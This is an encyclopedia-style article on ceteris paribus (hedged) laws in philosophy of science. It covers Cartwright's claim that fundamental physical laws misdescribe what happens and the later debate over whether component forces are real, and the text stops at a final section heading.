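# Ceteris paribus laws and regularities that hold only in shielded conditions

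## What a law of nature is and what "other things being equal" adds

A ceteris paribus law is a scientific law that holds only "other things being equal", as the Latin phrase means. The law that planets move in ellipses is an example, since a planet follows an exact ellipse only if nothing but the sun pulls on it. Philosophers also call these hedged laws and contrast them with strict laws, which hold everywhere without such a condition. Few philosophers expect to find strict laws in biology, psychology or economics, but they disagree about physics. Nancy Cartwright (1980) argued in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* that true laws without exceptions are scarce even there. In later work she traced most of the regular behaviour that physicists describe to shielded arrangements, such as laboratories and planetary systems, which keep disturbing factors out. Her critics reply that the fundamental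 laws of physics need no hedge.

### The traditional picture of a law

Until the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers of science largely agreed that a law of nature was a true statement of universal form, "whenever A, then B". It was also contingent, meaning that logic alone could not settle whether it held, and it supported counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) uses Newton's second law, F = ma, as one of its model cases.

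Support for counterfactuals matters because some true universal statements are plainly not laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives a well-known pair of examples: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and so are all uranium spheres. Both statements are very probably true throughout the history of the universe, yet only the one about uranium looks like a law. A uranium sphere a mile wide would far exceed the critical mass for a chain reaction, so nobody could assemble it. Apart from the shortage of gold, nothing comparable prevents a gold sphere of that size.

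Regularity theorists hold that laws of nature merely describe uniform patterns in what happens, while necessitarians hold that laws also involve some kind of physical necessity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, both camps accept that a law is a factual truth, that it is true at every time and place, that it contains no proper names, that it is a universal or statistical claim, and that it has (or can take) the form of a conditional. An exception to a supposedly universal law is therefore equally a problem for both.

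On the traditional account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim did much to establish, a law must be true, and strong evidence for it is not enough. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) considered counting a statement as a law if the evidence strongly favoured it. They rejected this weaker standard, giving the example of Bode's formula for the distances of the planets from the sun. The formula fitted the planets known in the 1770s but later failed for Neptune, so on the weaker standard it was a law for a while and then stopped being one. They thought it more natural to conclude that it had never been a law, although astronomers had once had good reason to think it was.

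Hempel and Oppenheim required unlimited scope only of fundamental laws. Kepler's laws concern a finite set of planets, and Galileo's law of fall concerns bodies near the surface of the earth, but both follow from wider laws together with some facts about the bodies in question. They called such laws derivative.

### Explanation by covering laws

The traditional picture did much of its work in a theory of explanation, which philosophers call the covering-law model or, in its simplest form, the deductive-nomological model. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws together with the circumstances in which it occurred:

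C₁, …, Cₖ (circumstances), L₁, …, Lᵣ (laws); therefore E (the event).

Hempel and Oppenheim illustrated the scheme with a thermometer. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury column briefly drops before rising quickly. The circumstances are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and has just entered hot water. The laws concern the thermal expansion of glass and mercury and the poor conductivity of glass. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the column sinks. Then it reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises. Anyone who knew these circumstances and laws beforehand could have predicted both changes. For Hempel and Oppenheim, prediction and explanation differ only in whether one already knows the outcome.

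Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction actually needs. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. And the premises must be true. Exceptions matter because of this last condition. If a statement of the form "whenever A, then B" fails in one case out of a thousand, it is false, and a deduction that uses it as a premise explains nothing, not even the 999 cases where B did follow A.

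Hempel and Oppenheim knew that working explanations often fall short of this. In the autumn of 1946 the price of cotton fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago temporarily suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a large speculator in New Orleans who had begun to sell his stocks, and smaller speculators who had panicked and copied him. Hempel and Oppenheim thought the explanation relied on some form of the law of supply and demand, applied to a market where supply had jumped. They already hedged it by specifying that demand was practically unchanged. They conceded that nobody could yet state such laws precisely and called the explanation incomplete.

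### Accepted laws that have exceptions

Many accepted laws are false if read as universal statements. Planets depart slightly from elliptical orbits because they are attracted by one another as well as by the sun. A heated gas expands, but not inside a rigid sealed vessel, where its pressure rises instead. Birds fly, except for penguins and birds with broken wings. Rising demand pushes up the price of a good in fixed supply, but petrol prices have sometimes stayed the same because a government regulated them. A thread breaks under a weight greater than its tensile strength, but in an example that the philosophers John Canfield and Keith Lehrer published in 1961, a magnet counteracts the weight and the thread holds.

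Ceteris paribus laws differ from statistical laws, which Hempel and Oppenheim defined as giving an explicit percentage of cases in which a certain result follows. "Birds can fly" includes no percentage, and a biologist who asserts it does not expect one to be added.

People nevertheless use such generalizations much as they use F = ma, to predict, explain and intervene in the world. One response is to insist that laws are universal and conclude that biology, psychology and economics contain no genuine explanations, which few are willing to accept. Another is to agree that these generalizations are not laws but deny that explanation needs universal laws. A third is to call them laws because they too support counterfactuals, which then requires an account of what a law with exceptions is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the choice between the last two may be partly a matter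 of terminology.

Another response keeps the traditional picture by holding that the exactly true laws are more complicated than the ones we have, whether or not anyone ever finds them. The philosopher Michael Scriven had observed in a 1959 paper that the laws scientists write down are, with few exceptions, inaccurate and limited in range. Cartwright denied that this entitles us to assume that other, exact laws exist, because nobody has tested the unknown laws or derived them from a higher theory. She thought it just as plausible that on most occasions no law at all determines what happens.

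### Four kinds of hedge

"Other things being equal" can mean different things, and much of the debate depends on distinguishing them. The standard classification, from Schurz's *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002), separates comparative hedges, which require other factors to stay constant, from exclusive hedges, which require disturbing factors to be absent.

A comparative hedge is closest to the literal Latin. Let X and Y be two quantities that describe a system, and let Z₁, …, Zₙ be all the other relevant quantities that X does not influence. A comparative law then has the form "if X increases while every Zᵢ keeps its value, Y increases (or decreases)". In Gay-Lussac's law, for example, X is the temperature of a gas, Y is its volume, and the pressure must stay the same. The claim that more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely is also comparative. Other influences may be present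 as long as they stay the same. The driver may be tired, provided she is equally tired in both situations being compared.

Experimenters can test comparative laws without listing the other factors. They split a sample at random, raise X in one half only, and compare Y across the two halves. Because the split is random, the halves otherwise differ only by chance. Strictly, though, the result holds only for the population the sample came from, and raising X may change something else unnoticed. For example, a new teaching method can beat an old one merely because its novelty motivated the teachers.

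Very few comparative laws hold whatever constant values the other factors have. One exception comes from Newtonian mechanics, where the total force on a body is the sum of its component forces and equals mass times acceleration. A larger component therefore makes the same difference to the total whatever the other forces are. Schurz proved that an unrestricted law of this kind links a cause to its effect exactly when the causes do not interact, in a technical sense that he defined. Causes in moderately complex systems usually do interact, and two comparative laws may then fail to cover cases in which both factors change. In Cartwright's example, salt in the water shortens the time potatoes take to cook at a given altitude, and a higher altitude lengthens it at a given saltiness. Neither generalization covers a cook who both salts the water and moves to a higher altitude.

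An exclusive hedge is more demanding. An exclusive law has the form "A leads to B, provided that disturbing factors are absent". Kepler's ellipse needs an exclusive hedge because even a steady pull from another body would spoil the ellipse. Cartwright remarked that for such cases "other things being right" would be a better translation than "other things being equal". Some laws carry both hedges. For example, the law that rising demand raises prices requires that supply stay constant and that no regulator fix the price. Most of the philosophical literature is about exclusive hedges, so from here on "hedged law" means a law with an exclusive hedge unless noted otherwise.

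Exclusive hedges divide further into definite and indefinite. A hedge is definite if someone can write out the missing condition, so that the law becomes a strict one:

For all d: if A(d) and C(d), then B(d).

For Kepler's law, d is a planet, A(d) means that d orbits a star, B(d) means that its path is an ellipse, and C(d) means that no force acts on the planet or the star except their mutual gravity. Once the law includes C, it needs no "other things being equal" clause. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) call such a clause lazy when it replaces a condition that the physicist could have stated but didn't.

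An indefinite hedge is hard to treat this way. There is no obvious end to the things that might stop a bird from flying, and for any finite list that C rules out, one can think of another. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some writers expect an exact statement of such a regularity to be infinitely long. Canfield and Lehrer drew a similar conclusion from their thread example. Even if the law includes "and no magnet is present", it still needs a further clause to exclude whatever else might hold the weight up. The only option left is a blanket condition that excludes any disturbing factor. The worry that a law with such a condition is either false or empty has shaped the later discussion.

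A long list of exceptions is weak evidence that a hedge is indefinite, however. Marc Lange argued that the law of thermal expansion, on which a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, would need endless qualifications, such as that nobody is hammering on one end and that no rigid casing grips the bar on four of its six sides. Earman and colleagues answered that the list is endless only in everyday language. In the vocabulary of physics, a single condition covers every item: no external stresses act on the boundary of the bar. They also separate hedges that scientists cannot yet spell out from hedges that nobody could spell out even with complete knowledge. The first kind calls for more research, and only the second would be a distinctively philosophical problem. Their reply works well for the metal bar, but it is much less clear that biology has, or could have, a single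 term that covers all the exceptions to a generalization about flight.

### How the phrase became a philosophical problem

Cicero used the expression in a non-technical sense, in a remark on whom to help first when other things are equal. Scholastic writers on trade took it up from the end of the thirteenth century, and the economists John Stuart Mill, John Elliott Cairnes and Alfred Marshall later made it, or the idea behind it, part of their method. Philosophers of science came to it through questions about testing. Rudolf Carnap pointed out in 1956 that a test is reliable only if the experimenter excludes or controls disturbing factors. The topic became central in the 1980s through arguments about physics and psychology. In physics, Cartwright used the hedge to argue against the covering-law model, with Snell's law of refraction as her main case. Such laws are false without the hedge,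 as physicists know. Adding it may make them true, but they then cover only the few cases where conditions are right, although scientists use them to explain many others. In psychology, the argument began with Donald Davidson, who held that precise laws require a comprehensive closed system, which only physics offers, so there can be no strict laws of the mind. Jerry Fodor objected in 1987 that we successfully use generalizations such as "people try to do what they believe will get them what they want" to predict and explain what people do. He agreed that these have exceptions, but held that they are neither false nor uninformative, and that somebody ought to explain how that is possible.

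This history raises three questions. The first is whether hedged laws are true, and whether any laws, perhaps those of fundamental physics, are true without a hedge. Earman and colleagues say that physics has strict laws and that hedged ones are not laws at all. The second is what a hedged law means: what happens when nothing interferes, what normally happens, or what a thing tends to do even while something else prevents it. The third is whether a law that holds in a laboratory, where an experimenter has removed the disturbing factors, is a guide to what happens outside it, where those factors remain.

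## The argument that fundamental laws misdescribe what happens

Cartwright argued in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980) that the fundamental laws of physics, the obvious candidates for laws that hold without a hedge, describe the world less accurately than the generalizations of biology do. J. J. C. Smart had held that biology has no genuine laws, because any general claim about something as complicated as an organism will have exceptions, and others inferred that biology is a second-rate science. Cartwright answered that, if that inference is good, physics is the second-rate science. A zoology textbook's report that American knife fish hide by day and come out at night is mostly true, but the law of gravitation is not even mostly true if it is read in the same way, as a report of what objects do.

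### The facticity view

Cartwright argued against the view that laws of nature describe facts about reality. She thought it so deeply entrenched that nobody had named it, and she called it the facticity view, a name she credited to John Perry. On this view, a law describes the behavior of real things such as quarks, mice or genes, and it is true if they behave that way, or nearly enough.

The allowance for near misses matters because Cartwright was interested in laws that physicists themselves know to fail in whole classes of cases but still use, rather than in small inaccuracies. She also believed that every precise quantitative law in physics is slightly wrong, but she explained in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* that this was a different point.

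### Two charged spheres

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = Gmm′/r²,

where m and m′ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. Take two spheres of 1 kg each with their centres 1 m apart. According to the law, they attract each other with a force of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons.

If each sphere also carries the same electric charge q, the spheres repel each other with a force that Coulomb's law gives as kq²/r², where k is about 8.99 × 10⁹. This repulsion equals the gravitational attraction when kq² = Gm², which makes q about 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs. That is a surplus of about 540 million electrons on each sphere, compared with the roughly 10²⁶ electrons that a kilogram of iron contains. The net force between the spheres is then zero at any distance, because both forces fall off with the square of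 the distance. If the charge on each sphere doubles, the repulsion quadruples, and at a separation of one metre the spheres push each other apart with a net force of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons.

If the law of gravitation states the force between any two bodies, it is therefore false of these spheres and of every other pair of charged bodies. Cartwright pointed to the electrons and protons in an atom. The electric force between a single electron and proton is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational force. Coulomb's law is also false on this reading, since every charged body with mass is a counterexample to it. Cartwright concluded that neither law is even approximately true.

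### Adding the hedge

The natural reply is that physicists leave a condition unstated. The full law would be that *if no forces other than gravitational ones are at work*, two bodies attract each other with a force of Gmm′/r². Cartwright accepted that this law is true, or at least true according to Newtonian theory. It gives the right force for the uncharged spheres but does not apply to the charged ones, because they do not meet the condition. Strictly, almost nothing meets it, since ordinary matter consists of charged particles, but the sun and the planets come close enough for most of astronomy.

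Cartwright objected that physicists want the law of gravitation mainly for complicated cases, to which the hedged law does not apply. Asked why the charged spheres stay where they are, a physicist would answer that gravity pulls them together with 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons and their charges push them apart equally hard. Following John Stuart Mill, Cartwright called this explanation by composition of causes, which accounts for a complex result by citing the separate causes and the law of each. It works only if each law has the same form in combination as it has alone. But then a law that helps to explain what happens has to give a different force from a law that describes it. A true description would put the force between the charged spheres at zero, while the explanation needs a force of 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Physicists would say that the gravitational and electrical forces are both present and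 add as vectors, but Cartwright denied that the component forces are real.

The essay's central dilemma is that a law in the form needed to explain complex cases is false as a description, but if physicists hedge it until it is true, it explains only the simple cases. Cartwright reprinted the essay as the third chapter of *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). Aramburu (2015), in *Ley verdadera, explicación y descripción en un argumento de Nancy Cartwright*, notes that the philosopher Mauricio Suárez regards this trade-off between truth and explanation as the book's central thesis.

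One could try to escape the dilemma by writing a single law for bodies that have both mass and charge:

net force = (kqq′ − Gmm′)/r²,

where a positive value means repulsion. Cartwright agreed that this law states exactly what happens. She called such combined laws "super laws" and had three reservations about them. They may be uninformative: it does not explain why a quail in the garden bobs its head as it walks to say that all quails do. Even a good one can leave out how the result comes about, which in this case is that gravity and charge work against each other. And for many combinations of causes nobody has one.

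Cartwright took her example of a missing super law from the study of flow. Fick's law, which dates from 1855, relates the rate at which a substance diffuses through a mixture to how steeply its density changes from place to place. It holds only when differences in density are the sole cause of the flow. In a liquid mixture, differences in temperature drive a further flow, known as the Soret effect. Physicists get a corrected law for this pair of causes by assuming that the two effects add. They had no general recipe for other pairs, and an engineer told Cartwright that the methods of statistical mechanics then available could not handle about 90 per cent of engineering systems. This is good evidence that scientists often explain without a combined law, but much weaker evidence that no such law exists, since the engineer was talking about which methods people could use in practice.

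### Snell's law and the camellias

In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, Cartwright had reached a similar dilemma from optics. Snell's law concerns a ray of light that passes from one transparent material into another:

sin θ / sin θₜ = n₂/n₁,

where θ and θₜ are the angles that the incoming and the refracted ray make with the perpendicular, and n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials. A ray that enters glass from air at 30 degrees, for example, bends to about 19.5 degrees. Miles Klein's textbook *Optics* presents the law on page 21 without any qualification. Some 500 pages later, Klein derives it from electromagnetic theory, and it turns out to hold only for isotropic materials, whose optical properties are the same in every direction. In an anisotropic material, such as a calcite crystal, there are generally two refracted rays.

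The law as stated on page 21 is therefore false. Cartwright argued that reading it as a claim about what mostly happens does not help, because most media are anisotropic. Most crystals are, but air, water and ordinary glass are isotropic, so her argument depends on how one counts media. The refined law, restricted to isotropic materials, is true but does not apply to calcite. Physicists still keep the unrefined law, and Cartwright's explanation was that it licenses a way of explaining. In a nearly isotropic material the two rays lie close together and near the angle that Snell's law gives, so physicists explain their direction as they would in an isotropic material. They may have good reasons for this, but no law they have stated requires it.

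The hedges on Snell's law and the law of gravitation are the kind that Earman and colleagues call lazy, because an explicit condition can replace each one. For Snell's law, the condition is that the materials are isotropic. This does not affect Cartwright's dilemma, which depends on how few cases a law covers once the condition is written in. Electromagnetic theory is a bigger problem for the Snell's law example. It covers calcite as well as glass, and physicists can derive both rays from it, so its laws are true of the crystal and also explain what happens in it. Cartwright acknowledged that her point concerned explanations people gave before they had that theory. Snell's law therefore illustrates what happens with a derived law of limited scope, and the claim that *fundamental* laws are false has to rest on gravitation.

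Cartwright also gave an everyday case with no covering law. She knew that camellias grow well in rich soil but that their roots cannot stand heat, and she planted some in composted manure that was still warm. Many of them died, and she was confident that the heat had killed them. Yet there is no law that camellias die in soil that is both rich and hot, since some thrive in it. Even if there were an irreducibly statistical law that exactly 62 per cent of camellias die in those circumstances, someone who knew it would still need a gardening book to learn that the heat explains the deaths and the richness explains the survivors.

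Cartwright at first concluded from such cases that scientific explanation commonly does without laws of nature. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, she called that conclusion absurd, because scientists explain the effects of single causes and of combined causes in the same way, by citing laws. She decided instead that the laws they cite do not state facts.

### What Cartwright denied and what she accepted

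Cartwright contrasted her view with those of two other critics of realism. Bas van Fraassen doubted that we have good grounds for believing in unobservable things such as electrons, but Cartwright said she had no quarrel with them. Hilary Putnam held that no statement represents reality as it is in itself, not even the statement that there are cookies burning in the oven. Cartwright thought that plenty of statements do, including many generalizations of biology and engineering. She doubted only the abstract laws that physicists use to explain phenomena. In the next chapter of the book, she summed up her position as being for causes and against laws, meaning that one should believe the causal claims of modern physics but not its explanatory laws.

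Philosophers call this position entity realism or experimental realism. As Suárez describes it in *Experimental Realism Reconsidered*, one can be justified in believing that an unobservable thing exists without being justified in believing the best current theory about it. For example, a physicist may be sure that electrons caused the tracks in a bubble chamber but remain uncommitted about the theory's equations.

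### Does the law of gravitation concern the total force?

The argument from the charged spheres works only if the law of gravitation is a claim about the whole force between two bodies. Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, objected that it is not. He took Cartwright to assume that a law must either state what actually happens or be false, and he called this a false choice. The law of gravitation concerns a force that masses exert on each other, and by itself it implies nothing about how they will move. Newton's second law does concern motion, but that is no reason to require every law to do so.

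Cartwright quoted Richard Feynman, who wrote that two bodies exert "a force between each other" which varies with their masses and distance. She objected that *the* force between two charged bodies is not Gmm′/r². That is correct, but it doesn't contradict Feynman's sentence, because "a force" allows for others. The charged spheres attract each other with 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, as the law requires, and they also repel each other, so they are not a counterexample to the law as he worded it.

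Cartwright foresaw this. She suggested a better formulation, on which the law gives only "the force due to gravity", and replied that no such separate force exists when gravity and electricity act together. So her argument depends on the claim that component forces are unreal, as well as on the observation that charged bodies do not behave as gravity alone would make them behave. If component forces are real, the law of gravitation is not false of the spheres.

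Spurrett thought it beyond dispute that, except in unusual and often controlled conditions, the laws of physics do not describe what actually happens. Like Cartwright, he gave up the facticity view, and he disagreed with her only about whether the laws are therefore false. In his view, the law of gravitation is true of every pair of masses, but nobody can predict from it how two bodies will move without knowing what other forces act on them and how the forces combine. In 1980 Cartwright had considered a related response, reading the laws as truths about the causal powers of bodies. She found no existing account of such powers satisfactory, and later developed her own account of what she called capacities.

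### How Cartwright restated the position

In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Cartwright (1994) wrote that she had been "deluded about the enemy". Her target was now fundamentalism, the view that some laws of physics hold everywhere and without exception, rather than realism. She was now willing to suppose that the laws of mechanics are literally true of the systems that physicists can model well, but she denied that this is a reason to think them true of everything else.

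Her example was F = ma, which she took to mean that, *if nothing interferes*, a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass. Cartwright thought the condition was needed because some causes of motion may not be forces of any kind that mechanics can represent. If only forces could interfere, the condition would be redundant, since F already stands for the total force. She borrowed a case from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square in Vienna and a physicist has to predict where it will land. Mechanics provides a partial model, which treats the bill as an unsupported object near the earth and includes the force of gravity. Fundamentalists believe that a complete model exists in principle, even if nobody ever builds it. In Cartwright's view, the successes of mechanics elsewhere do not support this belief. The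 bill does not refute mechanics either, because nobody can test a theory on a case without first describing the case in the theory's terms.

Cartwright said that someone must produce a molecular model that predicts the bill's motion before we can reply, without begging the question, that wind consists of molecules that each exert a force when they hit the bill. Engineers do calculate the force of moving air on aeroplanes, but they build the aeroplanes to fit models that they know will work, whereas the bill "comes as it comes".

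Spurrett's objection does not affect this version of the argument, which does not require reading the law of gravitation as a law about the total force. This version also establishes less, because the bill could obey F = ma throughout its flight even if no one has a model of it. Jonathan Walmsley put this point to Cartwright in a 1998 interview for The Philosophers' Magazine. She conceded it, but asked why anyone should believe that the laws hold where no one can model the situation. She was willing to extrapolate from successful models to situations of the same kind, and regarded anything further as a leap of faith. Walmsley also observed that physics covers far more now than it did in the seventeenth century. She agreed, but said that physicists had achieved this largely by inventing new theories, such as electromagnetism, and that Newton's followers had been wrong to expect his laws to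 cover everything. Asked whether some events fall under no law at all, she answered "Maybe", and said that no good argument settles the matter.

In the same interview she said she did not think she had ever described *How the Laws of Physics Lie* as an attack on realism, only as an attack on the truth of certain abstract principles. This is a fair account of the book's argument but not quite of its wording. In the 1980 essay she remarked that her claim sounded like an anti-realist doctrine and added "Indeed it is", then warned that the label could mislead.

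Cartwright made a bolder claim in a more recent interview, in Academia Europaea's *Building Bridges 2022 Spotlight Series* (2022). In 1998 she had said only that nobody has good reason to believe in universal laws, but in the interview she said, "Even in principle, it's not all physics." She said that even God could not derive how a laser works from the best ultimate theories of physics without a great many facts from outside the subject. Her evidence was her study of how scientists use quantum theory to deal with lasers and superconductors, where they always had to combine it with other knowledge. That is evidence about scientific practice, and she acknowledged the gap between practice and principle with the words "as far as I can see".

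## Whether component forces are real

Cartwright's case against the law of gravitation therefore depends on her claim that component forces are unreal. Physicists add these forces as vectors, which have both size and direction, and call the sum the resultant, or net force. For example, forces of 3 newtons north and 4 newtons east add up to a force of 5 newtons along the diagonal of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4. Cartwright accepted this arithmetic but denied that the 3-newton and 4-newton forces exist in nature.

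### Mill's composition of causes

John Stuart Mill took mechanics as his model of how causes combine in *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill wrote that if one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body moves exactly as far in each direction as that force alone would have carried it. Suppose a constant force of 3 N north and another of 4 N east act for two seconds on a 1 kg body initially at rest. The first alone would carry it 6 metres north, and the second alone 8 metres east. Together they carry it 10 metres along the diagonal, to a point 6 metres north and 8 metres east of its starting point. Mill concluded that in such cases no cause defeats another, even when their effects cancel.

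Mill contrasted this with how causes combine in chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen form water, which lacks the distinctive properties of either gas, and nobody could work out what water is like by adding up what the two gases do separately. As Spurrett points out, Mill still held that chemists could eventually deduce such results if they learned enough about factors other than the ingredients.

Cartwright objected to Mill's account of component effects even in mechanics, his main example. "Nature does not 'add' forces", she wrote; people add the numbers that represent them. Mill had treated each separate effect as part of the total effect, as the left half of a table is part of the table. Cartwright replied that a body moving steadily north-east never travels due north, so its motion has no northward part. Similarly, a body at rest stays still when two equal forces pull it in opposite directions,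 but Mill's account implies that they have moved it several feet to the left and several feet to the right.

This objection is about motions, and Wilson (2009) pointed out in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* that it doesn't carry over to forces. Two causes can both exist even if their joint effect doesn't divide into a piece for each. Bertrand Russell had raised the doubt about forces themselves in 1903, writing that components are not parts of their resultant. Ernest Nagel answered in 1963 that a sum need not contain the things summed, and that scientists have to find out by experiment how a given kind of quantity adds. Spurrett compares Cartwright to a bank customer who expects to withdraw the very notes she deposited. The comparison shows that a sum can be genuine without containing its terms, but not that the terms still exist, since the bank may have given the notes to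 someone else.

### Creary's reply

Lewis Creary defended components in *Causal Explanation and the Reality of Natural Component Forces* (1981). He distinguished laws of causal influence from laws of causal action. A law of influence, such as Coulomb's law or the law of gravitation, states which forces are at work in a situation. A law of action states what those forces bring about together. For Creary, Newton's second law is a law of action. If forces F₁, …, Fₙ act on a body of mass m, its acceleration is

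a = (F₁ + … + Fₙ)/m.

Each of the forces in the brackets is real. Physicists calculate their sum, but no additional force corresponds to it. On this account, the law of gravitation is true of the charged spheres.

Creary believed only in natural components of force, which arise from a real cause such as a mass or a charge. He called components that depend on a choice of directions mathematical. For example, someone who studies a crate on a ramp usually splits its weight into one part along the slope and another at right angles to it, but could choose any other pair of directions. Creary's distinction avoids the objection that a believer in components must believe in infinitely many forces, since a vector can be split in infinitely many ways.

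Cartwright replied when she reprinted her essay in 1983. She and Creary agreed that the two components and the resultant could not all be real. She had assumed the resultant was real because she was trying to explain the force on the spheres, whereas Creary was trying to explain their motion. She called his account plausible for mechanics and wrote that he "may well be right about resultant and component forces". This was a large concession, because much of her case had rested on denying his view. Her remaining objections concerned causes other than forces.

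Spurrett reached a conclusion close to Creary's by drawing on the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who held that laws describe tendencies. An airliner in its hangar has the power to fly but isn't using it, whereas an aspirin may be acting even while the headache persists. Gravity between the charged spheres is like the aspirin, because it acts even though something else prevents its usual result. Spurrett also thought it arbitrary to restrict the law of gravitation to masses on which nothing else acts, since physicists successfully combine forces to calculate the paths of spacecraft and projectiles.

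One of his examples is awkward for Cartwright, who believed in electrons. To measure the electron's charge, Robert Millikan had to combine the electric and gravitational forces on an oil drop. In the simplest version of his experiment, an electric field E holds a charged drop of mass m motionless, and the drop's charge q follows from qE = mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. However, someone who believes only in resultant forces can use the same equation to state when the resultant is zero.

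### An effect caused twice over

Some hold that only resultant forces exist, some that only component forces do, and some that both do. Wilson's main argument is against the third view. According to Newton's second law, the resultant is enough to produce the acceleration, but the components acting together are also enough. The resultant is not identical to either component, and it is not simply the pair of them, since it has a single size and direction. If all of them exist, every such acceleration has two complete causes, which Wilson thinks absurd.

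The resultant can't be a whole with the components as its parts either, because a component may be larger than the resultant and point in another direction. Wilson also considers a chain in which the components cause the resultant, which then causes the acceleration. She rejects it because a force that acts alone causes acceleration directly, and so presumably does the same when other forces are present. This is the weakest step in her argument, because a force that acts alone is its own resultant. The case therefore doesn't show that components can cause acceleration without a resultant.

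Wilson concludes that we must give up either component or resultant forces, and she gives up components. Her reasons are that F = ma contains a single force and that we feel a single force. A rider pinned to the wall of a spinning fairground ride does not feel gravity separately from the push outwards. Rowbottom (2016), in *On Component Forces in Physics*, disputes both reasons. At least one popular university textbook writes the second law with an explicit sum of forces, and Newton never wrote F = ma. Nobody hit by a boxing glove could tell whether one strong spring or two weaker ones side by side drove it, so our failure to feel two forces is poor evidence that there is only one. Rowbottom sides with Creary, partly because spring balances can measure component forces. If three balances hold a cylinder at rest, each is still deformed and shows a reading.

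Because Wilson denies that component forces are real, she has to explain what the law of gravitation describes when other forces are present. She offers two solutions. The law might hold only where other influences are negligible, which would make it a hedged law. It could still help to explain cases where several causes act together, because a further law determines the outcome from what each cause would do alone. Alternatively, the law might describe a stable disposition that shows itself as a force when it acts alone and as something other than a force when it acts in combination.

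Massin (2017), in *The Composition of Forces*, objects that the first solution restricts a physical law for purely philosophical reasons, and that it may be hard to define "alone" without mentioning component forces. He objects to the second solution because it makes the word "force" change its meaning from one case to the next, and because nobody has said what the other manifestation is. He argues that both component and resultant forces exist. In his example, Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10. The resultant of 10 newtons is the part of Tybalt's push that Juliet's pull does not counteract. It is not a new force alongside the others, so Romeo's fall is not caused twice and no force is counted twice. If the resultant were a third force on Romeo, Newton's second law would require adding it to the other two, which would double his acceleration.

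### A rope pulled at both ends

If two people pull on the ends of a rope with 100 newtons each, the net force on the rope is zero, just as it would be if the rope were floating slack in space. Yet the pulled rope is longer, and it snaps back if someone cuts it. Someone who thinks component forces are real can easily explain the difference by saying that two forces act on the pulled rope and none on the slack one.

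Someone who believes only in resultants could use them to distinguish the pulled rope from the slack one, but only while the pulled rope is stretching. When the pull begins, the ends accelerate outwards before the middle has moved, and the parts separate. Once the rope has settled, every part stays at rest, so the resultant on each part is zero, as in the slack rope. The two ropes then differ in the arrangement of their parts and the energy stored in them. If the pulled rope has stretched by one centimetre in proportion to the pull, it stores half a joule. Wilson gives this kind of answer for two evenly matched arm wrestlers, whose hands feel pressure although the net force on each is zero. She suggests that the positions of the parts and their potential energy can account for what the wrestlers feel and for what would happen if one of them let go.

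The rope therefore does not prove that components exist. Resultants that acted earlier explain how it became longer, and its present state explains why it snaps back. But the resultants-only view has to give up tension as engineers understand it. A tension of 100 newtons is the force with which each half of the rope pulls on the other. Each half is also pulled by a hand, so the tension is only one of two forces on it and is therefore a component. Wilson has to say that the taut rope contains no such pull, only an arrangement that would produce a net force if someone cut the rope.

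A point particle is a harder case because it has no parts to separate. Spurrett describes a charged body that hangs motionless above the ground because an electric force balances its weight. If the body is a point, nothing inside it distinguishes it from a particle on which nothing acts. Spurrett argues that Cartwright cannot explain why it stays put, since on her view no forces are present. Wilson answers that a resultant of zero explains this, and that a force of zero is different from no force. But that doesn't explain why the resultant is zero, and potential energy helps less here than it did with the rope. If the electric and gravitational fields are uniform, the particle's electrical energy falls with height as fast as its gravitational energy rises, so its total potential energy is the same everywhere, as it is for a free particle. Only the separate energies vary with height, and an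 explanation that relies on them replaces component forces with component energies.

Wilson could still say that the difference lies in the particle's surroundings, which include the earth below it and the charged plates that produce the field. However, the surroundings also provide the best argument for components. By Newton's third law, when one body exerts a force on another, the second exerts an equal and opposite force on the first. The particle therefore pulls the earth upwards and pushes the plates downwards, and a sensitive scale under the plates would register its weight. If the only force on the particle is a resultant of zero, neither of these forces has the equal and opposite counterpart that the law requires.

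Dethier (2019) points out in *Forces in a True and Physical Sense* that two models may predict the same motion for one body and still differ about the other bodies, because they pair its forces with different reactions. Astronomers relied on this pairing of forces with reactions. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unexplained force must come from some body, and so inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He also attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. In 1882 Simon Newcomb objected that any such planet would also have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that did not fit the observations.

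Dethier's argument is the strongest considered here, and it favours Creary's view that the forces in the laws of gravity and electricity are the real ones. Dethier limits it to Newtonian mechanics, mainly to gravity, and assumes that forces exist. General relativity does not treat gravity as a force.

### Causes that do not add

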